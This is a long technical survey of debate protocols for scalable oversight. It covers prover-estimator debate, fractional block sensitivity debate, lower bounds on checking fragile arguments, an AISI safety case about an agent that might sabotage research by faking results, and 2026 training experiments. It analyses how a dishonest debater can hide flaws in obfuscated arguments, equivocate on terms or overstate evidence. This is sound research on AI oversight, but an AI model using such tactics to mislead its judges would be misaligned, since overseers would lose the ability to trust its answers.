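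Alice now has to pick an interval and say whether Bob's 90% is too high or too low, and she knows no more about the intervals than he does. If a person judged her choice now and she had said "too low", she would be right nine times out of ten and gain a tenth of the stake each time. The tenth time she would lose nine tenths of the stake. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9, which is zero. "Too high" also averages zero. Splitting the interval again doesn't help her, because Bob then gives each smaller interval 99%, and 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 is also zero.

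Bob's error on the subclaim Alice picks is usually 1/*q* after one split and 1/*q*<sup>2</sup> after two. The better she hides the flaw, the closer Bob is to the truth about nearly every subclaim, and the less she can gain from his mistakes. In a recursive debate with the same two splits, she would have won 99 times out of 100.

Bob must keep his probabilities consistent. If he treated the ten 90% chances as independent, the chance that all ten subclaims are true would be about 35%. Alice could then gain by saying that his 0% for the main claim was too low. He therefore gives probabilities for whole combinations of answers, which lets him say that exactly one subclaim is false without saying which. Ten subclaims have 1,024 such combinations, and this large number is the method's main drawback.

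### How far small errors can carry

If an honest Alice's argument has many steps that must all hold, Bob can give each step a probability close to 100% and still conclude that her answer is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore ask how much small errors in the subclaims' probabilities can change the probability of the main claim. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε, the resulting probability for the main claim is off by at most ρ times ε. Arguments with a low ρ are therefore robust to small errors in Bob's probabilities.

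Suppose that a claim about caffeine is true if a majority of 90 studies support it, and that 60 of them do. The value of ρ follows in three steps:

1. To overturn the claim, at least 15 of the 60 supporting studies have to fail, which leaves 45 out of 90 and no majority.
2. If Bob is off by at most ε on each study, then on average no more than 60ε of the supporting studies fail in the random draw.
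3. Each draw that overturns the claim uses up at least 15 failures, so the chance of overturning it is at most 60ε/15, or 4ε.

So ρ is 4. Bob can reach this limit by saying that, with probability 4ε, a random group of 15 supporting studies fails together. Each study is in that group a quarter of the time, so he is off by only ε on each. But to move the main claim's probability from 100% to 0%, he has to be off by at least 25 percentage points on some study, which is large enough for Alice to find and exploit.

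Under the same majority rule, an argument is fragile when the margin is thin. If only 46 of the 90 studies support the claim, losing any one of them overturns the conclusion, and ρ is 46. When all *q* subclaims have to be true, ρ equals *q*. Researchers who combine medical studies often test for this kind of fragility by dropping one study at a time and seeing whether the conclusion changes. Complexity theorists call ρ fractional block sensitivity. Li and colleagues proved that it also sets the smallest number of human judgements such a debate can need.

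### What an honest prover earns

The completeness theorem covers questions for which Alice has a ρ-stable argument and can correctly answer every subclaim in it. On these questions, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> on average, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. With ρ = 4 and three levels (*d* = 3), this minimum is 1/256, which is the full opening stake.

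A lie by Bob only raises her payoff. Suppose he gives her correct answer a probability of 0%, so that she loses the opening 1/256:

1. To keep his estimates consistent with 0%, Bob has to be off by at least 25% on one of the subclaims. Alice picks the worst one.
2. To stay consistent with that error, he has to be off by at least a quarter as much one level down, or 6.25%.
3. At the lowest level, he still has to be off by about 1.6%.
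4. A person confirms the last subclaim, and Alice gains 1.6% of a stake of 1, which is 1/64.

Bob avoided a loss of 1/256 but lost 1/64. He can't do better by admitting the truth earlier. If he gives correct probabilities for all the subclaims in the first round, they contradict his 0%, and Alice wins that round's whole stake, which is also 1/64. The stakes have to rise by a factor of ρ because Bob's error can shrink by that factor at every level.

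A payoff of 1/256 is a weak signal in a game where the last round's payoff can vary by as much as 1, and each further level divides the signal by ρ. With six levels and the same ρ, it is 1/16,384. Stronger evidence makes the payoff much larger. If Alice supports each claim with three pieces of evidence, two of which would be enough, and all three are true, then ρ is 1.5 and she earns about 1/17 even with six levels.

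### Probabilities that Alice cannot fault

Soundness is harder to prove. In the factoring debate, Bob could work out good probabilities because the flaw was equally likely to be in any interval. Most arguments lack this regularity. The correct probability for each subclaim is 0% or 100%, and Bob may have no feasible way to find out which.

The estimator's probabilities only need to be good enough that Alice can't tell them apart from the truth. Similarly, a weather forecaster may not know whether it will rain on a particular day. But if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance, and a gambler can't tell which of those days will be dry, the gambler can't make money by betting against the forecast.

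Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always reach this standard. Their construction fixes Alice's strategy and improves Bob step by step:

1. At first, Bob gives every combination of answers the same probability.
2. Look for a test that Alice could carry out with a little extra computation and that gives a different average result, by more than a small amount δ, on the true answers than on answers drawn from Bob's probabilities.
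3. If there is such a test, shift Bob's probabilities to reduce the difference.
4. Repeat until no such test remains.

This is a form of gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks, and a standard theorem bounds the number of corrections it needs. The bound depends on δ and the number of combinations, but not on how hard the subclaims are. The finished Bob applies the corrections by calling on Alice's own strategy, without solving the subclaims.

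Alice's way of choosing a subclaim and a direction is itself one of the tests in step 2. If it earned her more than a tiny amount on average, step 4 would not have ended. Her only other income is the opening reward, and Bob's opening probability is indistinguishable from the truth as well, so on average she earns that reward only when her answer is right. Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is therefore a Bob who keeps her average payoff below

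*P*/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> + η,

where *P* is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is an error that a larger Bob can make smaller. With the figures above, an Alice who is right 90% of the time earns at most 0.9/256 plus η. This holds even if her arguments are unstable and nobody can solve her subclaims.

Nobody can carry out this construction in practice, because step 2 compares Bob's probabilities with the true answers. The proof shows that a Bob of limited size exists, but training would have to find him. In its 2025 safety case sketch, UK AISI said it was unclear whether any feasible algorithm could construct the two debaters.

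### The price of the estimator

In the proof, Bob has size O(*q* · 2<sup>3*q*</sup> · *n* · *d*<sup>2</sup>/η<sup>2</sup>), where *n* is the length of the question and size is the number of elementary operations, each of which may call Alice. The factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup> arises because Bob has to represent and correct a probability for each of the 2<sup>*q*</sup> combinations of answers.

| Subclaims per split (*q*) | 2<sup>3*q*</sup> |
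|---|---|
| 3 | 512 |
| 5 | 32,768 |
| 10 | about 1 billion |
| 20 | about 10<sup>18</sup> |
| 90 | about 10<sup>81</sup> |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat *q* as a fixed small number, so Bob's size grows only in proportion to the length of the question. The other factors can still be large. An Alice who is wrong on one question in ten loses 1/2,560 in the running example, so η must be smaller than that for training to detect her errors. With ten subclaims per split, three levels and a question of 1,000 bits, the formula gives about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, ignoring constant factors.

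This limits the most natural stable arguments. With 90 studies at each of three levels, Alice would have to write only 270 subclaims out of a tree with 729,000 leaves, far fewer than in doubly-efficient debate. But the guarantee is useless for splits as wide as 90. Narrow splits are practical, and the argument with three pieces of evidence shows that they can also be stable if nearly all the evidence agrees.

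The formula gives an upper limit on the computation Bob needs. A trained Bob might do well with much less, because neural networks don't store a separate number for every combination of answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say it is an open question how much of the computation is unavoidable.

The protocol also assumes that training gives Bob access to Alice's strategy. When a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the two are meant to be the same model or similar ones. If Alice were much stronger, she could steer the debate in ways that Bob's probability estimates couldn't account for. Such a protocol therefore needs some assurance that Bob knows what Alice knows.

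### Alice leads and Bob follows

The construction produces a Bob who can counter one particular strategy of Alice's, but he may need new probabilities if she changes it. The guarantee therefore applies to a game in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds to it. The outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium if Bob responds as well as possible and Alice has chosen the best strategy given that response. Alice can safely go first, because honesty earns her 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> against any Bob.

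Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in every approximate equilibrium of this sort, Alice answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly, as long as nearly all the questions have stable arguments whose subclaims she can answer. To reach such an equilibrium, they recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always trains against an opponent who has caught up with her. Their theorems don't show that ordinary training will reach one. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried it with small language models, and the debates failed to produce truthful reasoning.

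The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. In the factoring debate with two splits, an Alice who always says "too low" comes out slightly ahead 99 times out of 100 and loses all those gains in the remaining one. Her payoff in a single debate is therefore weak evidence about whether her answer was right, and the guarantee is not enough for someone who needs a verdict on one important question.

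The average payoff is still useful to a developer. If honest answers should earn Alice 1/256 and she earns much less, she is giving wrong answers, relying on fragile arguments or using subclaims she can't answer. A high payoff is reassuring only if Bob is playing well, because a weak Bob also loses points to a dishonest Alice.

### The error in the preprint

The June 2025 version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. Its definition of stability used conditional probabilities, such as the chance that the fifth subclaim is true given the answers to the first four. In the July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues replaced these with marginal probabilities, which give the chance that each subclaim is true when no other answers are given.

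Suppose that a claim is true if a majority of its nine subclaims are true, and that all nine are. If Bob's conditional probabilities are never off by more than 5%, whatever the answers to earlier subclaims, he can give at most about a one in 30,000 chance that five or more subclaims fail, so the error shrinks as it moves up the tree. If the 5% limit applies only to his marginal probabilities, he can give a 5% chance that all nine fail together, and his probability for the main claim is also off by 5%. By spreading the failures over groups of five, he can give the main claim a 9% chance of being false with the same error on each subclaim.

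Bob's conditional probabilities are badly wrong in the second case, because he says that if the first subclaim is false, the rest are certainly false too. But this matters only in the 5% of draws where the first subclaim is false. In the other 95%, his conditional probabilities are perfect, so Alice seldom has a large error to exploit.

The correction weakens the result. In the preprint, ρ was below 1, so errors had to shrink at every step up the tree. With marginal probabilities, ρ can't be less than 1 for any argument that can go either way, so the honest payoff falls with each level. The correction also requires Bob to give his full distribution over combinations of answers, so that Alice can work out the marginal probabilities.

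### Safe but not always useful

Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that they need stability for usefulness, not safety. Only the completeness theorem assumes it. If Alice uses an unstable argument for a false answer, Bob can still hold down her payoff. Instability therefore harms an honest Alice without helping a dishonest one.

Suppose Alice has a correct argument with six levels and ten subclaims at each split, all of which have to be true, and the developer has set the stakes for a ρ of 4. If Bob is honest, she earns 1/16,384. But Bob can claim that exactly one of the million leaves is false and that he doesn't know which. His probabilities are then consistent at every level, and he gives each leaf a 99.9999% chance of being true. When a person confirms the leaf Alice has chosen, she gains only one millionth. Bob's lie has cut her payoff by a factor of about 60, so she has almost no reason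 to prefer this correct answer to a false one.

The developer could protect her by setting the stakes for a ρ of 10, which is the true value for this argument. Her honest payoff would then be one in ten million, and the method would lose its advantage over checking leaves at random. It also has no advantage on the ten-level logic tree that Barnes and Christiano built. Each claim in that tree rests on two subclaims that must both be true, so ρ is 2 and the honest payoff is 1/2,048, for a tree with 1,024 leaves.

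Long proofs and exact calculations tend to have this structure, and they include some of the most valuable results a capable model could produce. UK AISI says the protocol returns no answer on unstable questions. Prover-estimator debate therefore fails at completeness on these questions, and an unconstrained system that answers them correctly outperforms it.

More evidence can sometimes make a fragile argument more reliable. If Alice can support each human judgement with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote, a few errors won't change the result. John von Neumann used the same idea in the 1950s to design reliable machines from unreliable parts. For the pull request, this would mean covering the code with enough overlapping tests that the conclusion doesn't depend on any single one.

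However, the repair again makes safety conditional, because the evidence must be independent. If nine studies all reuse one faulty dataset, a unanimous vote among them is no stronger evidence than a single study, and the repaired argument may be both stable and wrong. The protocol cannot check whether evidence is independent, so a person has to know this from elsewhere or hold a further debate about it. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether human judges could reliably tell if even three pieces of evidence are independent.

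### Barnes's objection

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but thought the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title was a bit misleading. Barnes also thought the result shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts.

Barnes sees two reasons such methods might work. One is that the problem may rarely come up in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct for most claims or because there is usually a short, stable argument for whatever a model knows. Barnes considers it plausible that the 2020 debaters relied too little on independent evidence. But translation from a language that a model learned only by reading seems to be a counterexample, and nobody knows how rare such cases are.

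The other hope is a protocol that can identify when debaters would have found a flaw if one existed. For example, their mathematical concepts would let them find a flaw in a proof about a primality test, but not in a search for factors. With such a protocol, judges could trust some long, fragile arguments that the debaters understand. Prover-estimator debate doesn't make this distinction and rejects both arguments as fragile.

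Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, asked Barnes to explain. Pfau suggested that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments would learn something important from the paper, that these arguments need only threaten completeness, not soundness. Barnes answered that this had always been the problem, since anyone can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is accepting the honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, and Barnes didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in the original post.

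The honest "Switch" tree from 2020 supports Barnes here, because any one of many errors could make it fail, so its ρ would be high. Barnes also remarked that the definition of stability seemed to exclude any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof in which every step must be right. The preprint's definition did exclude such arguments. The revised definition lets errors grow, but for a proof like this it also lets the honest payoff shrink just as fast.

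Barnes's reply understates the protocol's value in one respect. A judge who ignores every argument that might be obfuscated has to ignore nearly all long arguments, because a judge who sees only one path can't tell which are robust. Prover-estimator debate rewards long arguments if they are stable, without anyone reading them in full. Its contribution is to make an argument's usability depend on its stability rather than its length. How much of a model's knowledge this recovers depends on how often hard questions have stable arguments, and we can't determine that from the theory.

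Irving agreed with Barnes's comment and added that an argument must have subclaims Alice can answer, besides being stable and compact. Without this condition, one could rewrite any fragile computation in an algebraic form that spreads each error over many places, which would supply plenty of independent evidence. But an honest Alice would have no feasible way to answer the resulting questions.

They also agreed that experiments would have to decide how common the problem is. Irving thought that studies of debate since 2020 had been too weak to detect it. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each case, and a demanding standard, such as getting the right answer very reliably instead of beating a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Pfau proposed a test case about mathematical taste. The debaters can see a textbook's proof of theorem X but the judge can't, and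 they debate whether the proof uses theorem Y. A dishonest debater can offer a different, valid proof, so the honest one has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally choose. It is not obvious what independent evidence could support that argument.

### A safety case built on the protocol

UK AISI's sketch shows what a developer might want such a protocol for. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one, which Marie Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2025, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The agent works in a data center with no outside connection, and its developers train it through debate. They then have to defend four claims:

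- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
- An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
- The fraction stays small in use, because the debates and the training continue.
- So few errors can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

Prover-estimator debate, which was still unpublished at the time, supports the second claim. Buhl and colleagues reason that debate training can at best reproduce a slightly distorted version of the verdict people would reach by judging every leaf of the tree. The answers are right only if small distortions don't change that verdict, which is the stability assumption. They had no evidence that research questions satisfy this assumption and left that part of their diagram blank.

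Buhl and colleagues also found a problem that stability doesn't solve. Alice can use a term in different senses in different subclaims, as a dishonest debater did with "the iceberg" in 2020. Cross-examination catches this, but prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination of subclaims. They hoped that a later protocol would combine the two, and judged that the safety case as a whole was not strong with the techniques then available.

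## Fractional block sensitivity debate: the exact price of a fragile argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues ended the July 2026 version of their paper on prover-estimator debate by asking whether a protocol must reject fragile arguments, and they believed that any guarantee would have to be an average over many questions. Li and colleagues, all four of whom also worked on the July version, answered both points for debates that treat human judgement as a black box. Their protocol, fractional block sensitivity debate, gives a guarantee for each question. They also proved that fragile arguments take a lot of work to check under any rules.

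### The rules

Alice and Bob again argue over a tree of width *q* and depth *d*. Before they start, everyone agrees on a rule for working out a claim from its subclaims and a limit, ρ, on how fragile a split may be.

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true.
2. She splits it into *q* subclaims and says whether each one is true. Under the agreed rule, these answers must lead to her answer to the main claim, or she loses at once.
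3. Bob calculates how fragile the split is. If the result is above ρ, Alice loses at once.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. The debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim as the new claim.
5. After *d* levels, a person answers the one remaining question. Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob had to estimate how likely each subclaim was. Here he needs only the rule and Alice's answers, so he can play without knowing anything about the subject.

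In the factoring argument, Alice says that *x* is prime because none of ten intervals contains a factor. A single wrong answer would overturn her conclusion, so the split has a fragility of 10. If the limit is 4, she loses at step 3, and Bob doesn't have to run a primality test. She could pass the check by splitting the range in two each time, but after three levels she would still have an enormous interval that nobody can judge. She would need about 2,000 levels to get down to single numbers.

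### Measuring fragility

A group of subclaims is sensitive if changing Alice's answers to all of them would change the result. When every subclaim has to be true, each one is a sensitive group by itself. If a claim instead needs the support of a majority of 99 papers, and Alice says 66 support it, a sensitive group must include at least 17 of those 66, because changing 17 answers leaves 49 supporting papers, one short of a majority.

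Fractional block sensitivity measures how many sensitive groups fit into an argument without overlapping too much. Three separate groups of 17 fit among the 66 papers, with 15 papers left over. The fractional version also uses those 15 by letting groups overlap. Each group gets a weight, and the weights of the groups that contain any one subclaim can add up to at most 1. Spreading the weight evenly over all groups of 17 gives a total of 66/17, or about 3.9.

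Formally, let *f* be the agreed rule and *z* the list of Alice's answers. The fractional block sensitivity of *f* at *z* is

the largest possible value of Σ *w*<sub>*B*</sub>,

where *B* runs over the sensitive groups, every weight *w*<sub>*B*</sub> is at least 0, and for each subclaim *i* the weights of the groups containing *i* add up to at most 1.

This is a linear program, which maximizes a weighted sum within limits that are also weighted sums. Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (Ben-David, Hatami and Tal, 2016) describes the dual of this one. It puts as little total weight as possible on the subclaims themselves, while giving every sensitive group a total weight of at least 1. Bob solves the dual and picks subclaim *i* with probability *t*<sub>*i*</sub>/Σ*t*, where *t*<sub>*i*</sub>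 is its weight.

| Rule | Alice's answers | Smallest sensitive group | Fractional block sensitivity | Bob picks from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All must be true | 99 of 99 true | any one subclaim | 99 | all 99 equally |
| Majority | 50 of 99 true | any one of the 50 | 50 | the 50 equally |
| Majority | 66 of 99 true | any 17 of the 66 | about 3.9 | the 66 equally |

Fractional block sensitivity also appears in a simpler problem, in which a verifier knows what the input to a function is supposed to be and wants to confirm the output by reading as little of the input as possible. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) defines randomized certificate complexity as the expected number of positions such a verifier must read. This number equals fractional block sensitivity up to a constant factor.

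Bob can examine some subclaims more often than others. Suppose a claim holds if one key trial is sound and a majority of 99 other papers support it, and 66 of them do. The trial needs a weight of 1, because it can overturn the claim alone. Each supporting paper needs a weight of 1/17, because 17 of them must fail before the majority is lost. The sensitivity is the sum of these weights, 1 + 66/17, or about 4.9. Bob examines each subclaim in proportion to its weight, so he examines the trial about 20% of the time and each supporting paper about 1% of the time. If he chose evenly among all 100 subclaims, he would examine the trial only 1% of the time.

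A single fragile step therefore weakens the debate only a little. This matters because most real computations contain at least one, as AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* points out. For example, Alice may have to restate a vague question before she gives any evidence, and a bad restatement would ruin everything after it. If she claims that her restatement is faithful and that the restated claim is true, both must hold, so that level has a sensitivity of 2. The extra level halves Bob's minimum chance of exposing a lie.

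Fragility also depends on which answer Alice defends. If she says that a chain of 99 steps fails because step 7 is wrong, the only sensitive group is step 7, so the sensitivity is 1 and Bob goes straight to that step. Pointing out a known mistake takes little work even in the most fragile argument. The extra work arises when Alice has to show that there is no mistake.

### Why random choices expose a lie

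Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer to the main claim and her split passes Bob's check. Li and colleagues reason as follows:

1. At least one of her answers to the subclaims is wrong, because correct answers would have led to the correct result.
2. Her wrong answers together form a sensitive group, because correcting all of them would change the result.
3. Bob's weights give every sensitive group at least 1, out of a total of at most ρ. He therefore picks one of her wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ.
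4. Alice now has to defend a wrong answer one level down, where the same reasoning applies.

After *d* levels, the probability that Alice has already lost or is defending a wrong answer in front of a person is at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. Bob never learns which of her answers were wrong. This bound holds however much computing power Alice has and however cleverly she chose the subclaims.

The protocol works because a robust argument for a false conclusion must contain many errors. With 66 supporting papers out of 99 at each of three levels, a false main claim has at least 17 × 17 × 17 = 4,913 wrong leaves beneath it. Step 3 of the rules therefore enforces Barnes and Christiano's condition that random checking would have found a flaw.

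### What robust and fragile arguments cost

With a width of 99, three levels and a limit of 4, each debate exposes a wrong answer with probability at least 1/64. The full tree has 970,299 leaves. One debate is seldom enough, so Li and colleagues repeat it about ρ<sup>*d*</sup> log *n* times, where *n* is the length of the question. This makes the chance of missing a wrong answer very small for long questions. For a 95% chance of exposing one, a developer needs about three times ρ<sup>*d*</sup> debates:

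| Argument, three levels deep | ρ | ρ<sup>3</sup> | Debates for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of 99 papers support each claim | 4 | 64 | about 190 |
| 50 of 99 papers support each claim | 50 | 125,000 | about 370,000 |
| All 99 subclaims must be true | 99 | 970,299 | about 2.9 million |

All three trees have the same number of leaves. In the last row, the debates take three times as much work as reading every leaf once.

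The difference grows with depth. Suppose a developer can check a million leaves for each question. That is enough for a robust argument with nine levels, whose full tree would have about 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> leaves. If everything in the argument has to be true, a million checks are enough for only three levels, since a fourth would bring the tree to 96 million leaves.

The protocol mainly saves work for the debaters. Alice answers 297 subclaims in one three-level debate, so 190 debates take about 56,000 answers, compared with about 980,000 for the whole tree. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate could reduce the number of human judgements on such a tree to one. But the debaters would then have to work through all *q*<sup>*d*</sup> leaves, which is infeasible for most large trees.

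### A guarantee for each question

In prover-estimator debate, Bob's good strategy depended on Alice's and limited her payoff only on average. Here he uses the same strategy against every Alice, and his minimum chance of exposing her holds for each question she gets wrong. An honest Alice wins every debate on questions where she can find splits within the limit and answer all their subclaims. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy on those questions, meaning it is her best choice whatever Bob does. Li and colleagues expect training to be much more stable in such a game than in one where Bob has to keep adapting to Alice's strategy.

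The protocol also makes wide splits practical. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate was useless for splits as wide as 90 subclaims, but Bob can follow the new protocol for a vote among 99 papers with simple arithmetic. An irregular voting rule could still give him trouble, because the linear program has one condition for each sensitive group and 99 subclaims can form about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> groups. When the rule treats all subclaims alike, he can use the symmetry to avoid listing the groups.

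Honesty gives Alice only a small advantage in any single debate. With a limit of 4 and three levels, a lying Alice may still win 63 out of 64 debates, while an honest Alice wins all 64. With six levels, a lying Alice may lose only one debate in 4,096.

Errors by the judge make this margin harder to use. The theorems exclude such errors by defining the correct answer to a leaf as whatever the person says. If a real judge is wrong about one leaf in a hundred, an honest Alice has about an 85% chance of losing at least one of 190 debates. A single loss then doesn't prove that Alice lied, so the developer has to compare loss rates, which are 1% for an honest Alice and about 2.5% for a liar. Telling these apart reliably takes several hundred debates on the same question.

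### When exaggeration pays

Alice can do better by lying when a true claim has only narrow support. Suppose exactly 50 of 99 papers support a claim and the limit on sensitivity is 4. The claim is true, but if Alice answers honestly, her split has a sensitivity of 50, and she loses as soon as Bob calculates it. She does much better by saying that 66 papers support the claim. Sixteen of those answers are lies, and Bob picks one of them about 24% of the time. If she defends each lie with as few further lies as the limit allows, she loses only about 1.6% of three-level debates.

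Her answer to the main question is still correct, so the soundness theorem does not rule this out. But training would reward her for overstating the evidence. The debates would also hardly distinguish her from an Alice whose claim is false because only 49 papers support it. That Alice needs 17 lies instead of 16 and loses about 1.7% of the time.

The developer could raise the limit to 50, which would let an honest Alice present her narrow evidence as it is. But dishonest debaters could then use equally fragile splits, which would reduce Bob's minimum chance of exposing them from 1/64 to 1/125,000.

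Li and colleagues defend a strict limit by arguing that people should distrust fragile arguments built on fuzzy human judgements, much as Brown-Cohen and colleagues did for doubly-efficient debate. This is reasonable for a literature survey, where the difference between 49 and 50 papers means little, but less persuasive for a proof whose steps may each be perfectly clear.

### Why no other rules can do better

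A better protocol might seem able to avoid this cost. Li and colleagues proved that none can if it treats human judgement as a black box. They gave the judge every advantage by assuming that Bob is honest, that he and the judge work together as a single checker, and that this checker can see Alice's entire tree. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the checker may be wrong with probability at most ε, it must ask at least

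(1 − 2ε)ρ<sup>*d*</sup>

leaf questions. With three levels and an error rate of 5%, that is 58 questions when ρ is 4. When all 99 subclaims must be true at every split, it is about 873,000, or 90% of the leaves.

The count includes the questions that Bob answers himself by predicting what a person would say, so doubly-efficient debate doesn't contradict the theorem.

The proof is easiest to follow when everything has to be true:

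1. Suppose all 970,299 leaves are true, so the main claim is true, and the checker asks *m* questions.
2. Some leaf must be among those questions with probability at most *m*/970,299, because the checker can't concentrate on every leaf at once.
3. Imagine a second person who disagrees with the first about that leaf alone. By this person's judgement, the main claim is false.
4. Alice argues exactly as before. Unless the checker happens to ask about that leaf, it sees the same debate and reaches the same verdict, which is wrong for one of the two people.
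5. To be right at least 95% of the time in both cases, the checker has to give different verdicts with probability at least 90%. So *m* must be at least 90% of 970,299.

For other rules, a sensitive group replaces the single leaf. The weights in the linear program ensure that the checker will probably miss at least one such group if it asks too few questions.

The remaining step is to show that the sensitivity of the whole tree is at least ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. Li and colleagues prove this level by level. It also follows from older work on nested functions, in which each input of a function is itself the output of another function. *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, 2013) shows that, under fairly general conditions, the fractional measure for the nested function is the product of the measures at each level.

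Counting only separate groups would underestimate the cost. Gilmer and colleagues describe a six-input function with at most four non-overlapping sensitive groups. When copies of it are nested many times, the number of separate groups grows by a factor that approaches 4.5 per level, because leftovers at one level combine with leftovers at another. Earlier researchers had assumed a factor of 4 and drawn incorrect conclusions. In the example of the 66 papers, counting separate groups would give 3<sup>3</sup>, or 27, for three levels, when the true figure is about 58.

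Chen and colleagues describe an earlier, related proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan for the case where an AI system tries to convince a verifier without an opponent. In that case, if an answer depends on every judgement being right, the verifier has to check them all. Li and colleagues' theorem shows that an honest opponent can take over this checking but cannot reduce it.

Barnes and Christiano inferred a performance ceiling from their debates and rough calculations. For arguments in which every subclaim must be true, ρ equals *q*, and the ceiling is now proven within this model. If such an argument has too many leaves for Bob to check, no set of rules lets the judge reliably distinguish it from a false one, even though an unconstrained system that knows the answer can still give it.

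### Where the theorem stops

The bound applies to a particular argument, and the same conclusion may have a more robust one. A programmer might be unable to defend a long proof that some code is correct, but able to defend the weaker claim that the code passes nearly all of a large set of tests. The bound is unavoidable only for answers that have no robust argument, or none that Alice can find.

Li and colleagues also assume that no two leaves ask the same question. If all 99 subclaims of a split depended on one question, a single answer would settle them all. Real arguments contain repeated steps. A program may call the same library function in a thousand places, but a person needs to check that function only once. A long argument built from a small stock of repeated steps could therefore take far less work to check than its number of leaves suggests.

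A stronger assumption is that human judgement is a black box. The proof uses a hypothetical second person who agrees with the first on 970,298 questions and disagrees on one, with no other sign of the difference. People rarely differ in this way, because someone who accepts one step of a calculation will usually accept a similar step elsewhere. A debater could therefore sometimes infer an answer without asking, but the checker in the model can't use such patterns.

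Li and colleagues leave open two ways around the bound. The first is to have Bob use his own problem-solving ability. In their proof he picks subclaims by arithmetic alone, but in practice he could solve the same problems as Alice. The second is to exploit Alice's limited computing power. The proof lets her act as though the claim were true without difficulty, but a protocol might use a real Alice's limits to expose her. The planted questions in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* were an attempt to do this, but the researchers could not make the method work in general.

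AISI proposes related research on protocols that aim only to prevent deliberate mistakes. It expects these mistakes to do more damage than accidental ones, since a dishonest debater can choose where to put them. Such a protocol might therefore accept arguments that are too fragile for the present rules, but nobody has yet proved this.

The other way to get past the bound is to open the black box of human judgement. A single untrusted system can prove the result of a long computation, but the methods for doing this need access to the computation's internal steps. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could get such access to human judgement, because this would amount to reading the code that a person runs on. They think a weaker assumption about how people judge might be enough, such as the algebraic structure that Chen and colleagues assume in one of their protocols.

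## Training models by debate: what the 2026 experiments measured

The theorems about debate describe players who already play well, and developers would have to train models to play that way. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, they left open how to apply their recommendations to training language models, which they called the central empirical question their work raised.

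Experiments can also measure a performance ceiling directly. A developer can train one copy of a model through debate and another by rewarding correct answers, then compare the two. The second copy represents the unconstrained system, so the difference between them shows how much performance is lost by using debate. The comparison requires problems with answers that people can check, which are not the problems debate is meant for. Only two of the 2026 training experiments made this comparison, both in mathematics.

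### Prover-estimator debate with small models

Guan and Hou made the first attempt to train prover-estimator debate from start to finish. Their questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. Alice, the prover, and Bob, the estimator, both began as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which is very small by current standards. Two much stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, replaced the human judge.

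Training ran for up to 100 rounds. Guan and Hou updated Bob after every round and Alice after every fifth, in line with the theory. They trained Bob to output probabilities closer to the stronger models' verdicts on the subclaims. This gave Bob more help than the protocol provides, because in the protocol a person judges only the last subclaim.

Neither player learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed near 60%. In the transcript Guan and Hou published, his probabilities were close to 50% at every level, although he had access to the passage. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behavior barely differed from the original model's. Her subclaims also drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds.

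Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, because an equilibrium that rewards honesty may exist even though ordinary training cannot find it. They describe a plausible vicious circle. Incoherent subclaims get noisy verdicts, so Bob learns little from them and remains badly calibrated. The reward he gives Alice then carries almost no information about which of her subclaims were good.

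But weak models could start the same circle even under good rules. In a run of 100 rounds, Alice received at most 20 updates, and a penalty kept each one close to the original model, so she might well have barely changed even if the game was learnable. That would be hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which describes agents that "exploit estimator weaknesses". Guan and Hou list small models and shallow trees among their limitations, and they say that the results don't refute the protocol. They ran no test with deliberately hidden flaws. Showing that the problem is structural would require reproducing it with models that can write coherent subclaims.

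The experiment provides no evidence about a ceiling on performance. Guan and Hou describe two baselines, a model that answers directly and an ordinary debate, but report no accuracy for either. They did show that the theorems assume two skills, sensible decomposition and calibrated probabilities, and that training may have to teach both before the incentives can have any effect. They suggest training Bob alone on a cleaned-up set of subclaims until his probabilities are good, and only then training Alice against him.

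Under Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob would have nothing to estimate, but Alice would still have to write coherent subclaims. None of the experiments described here trained models under it.

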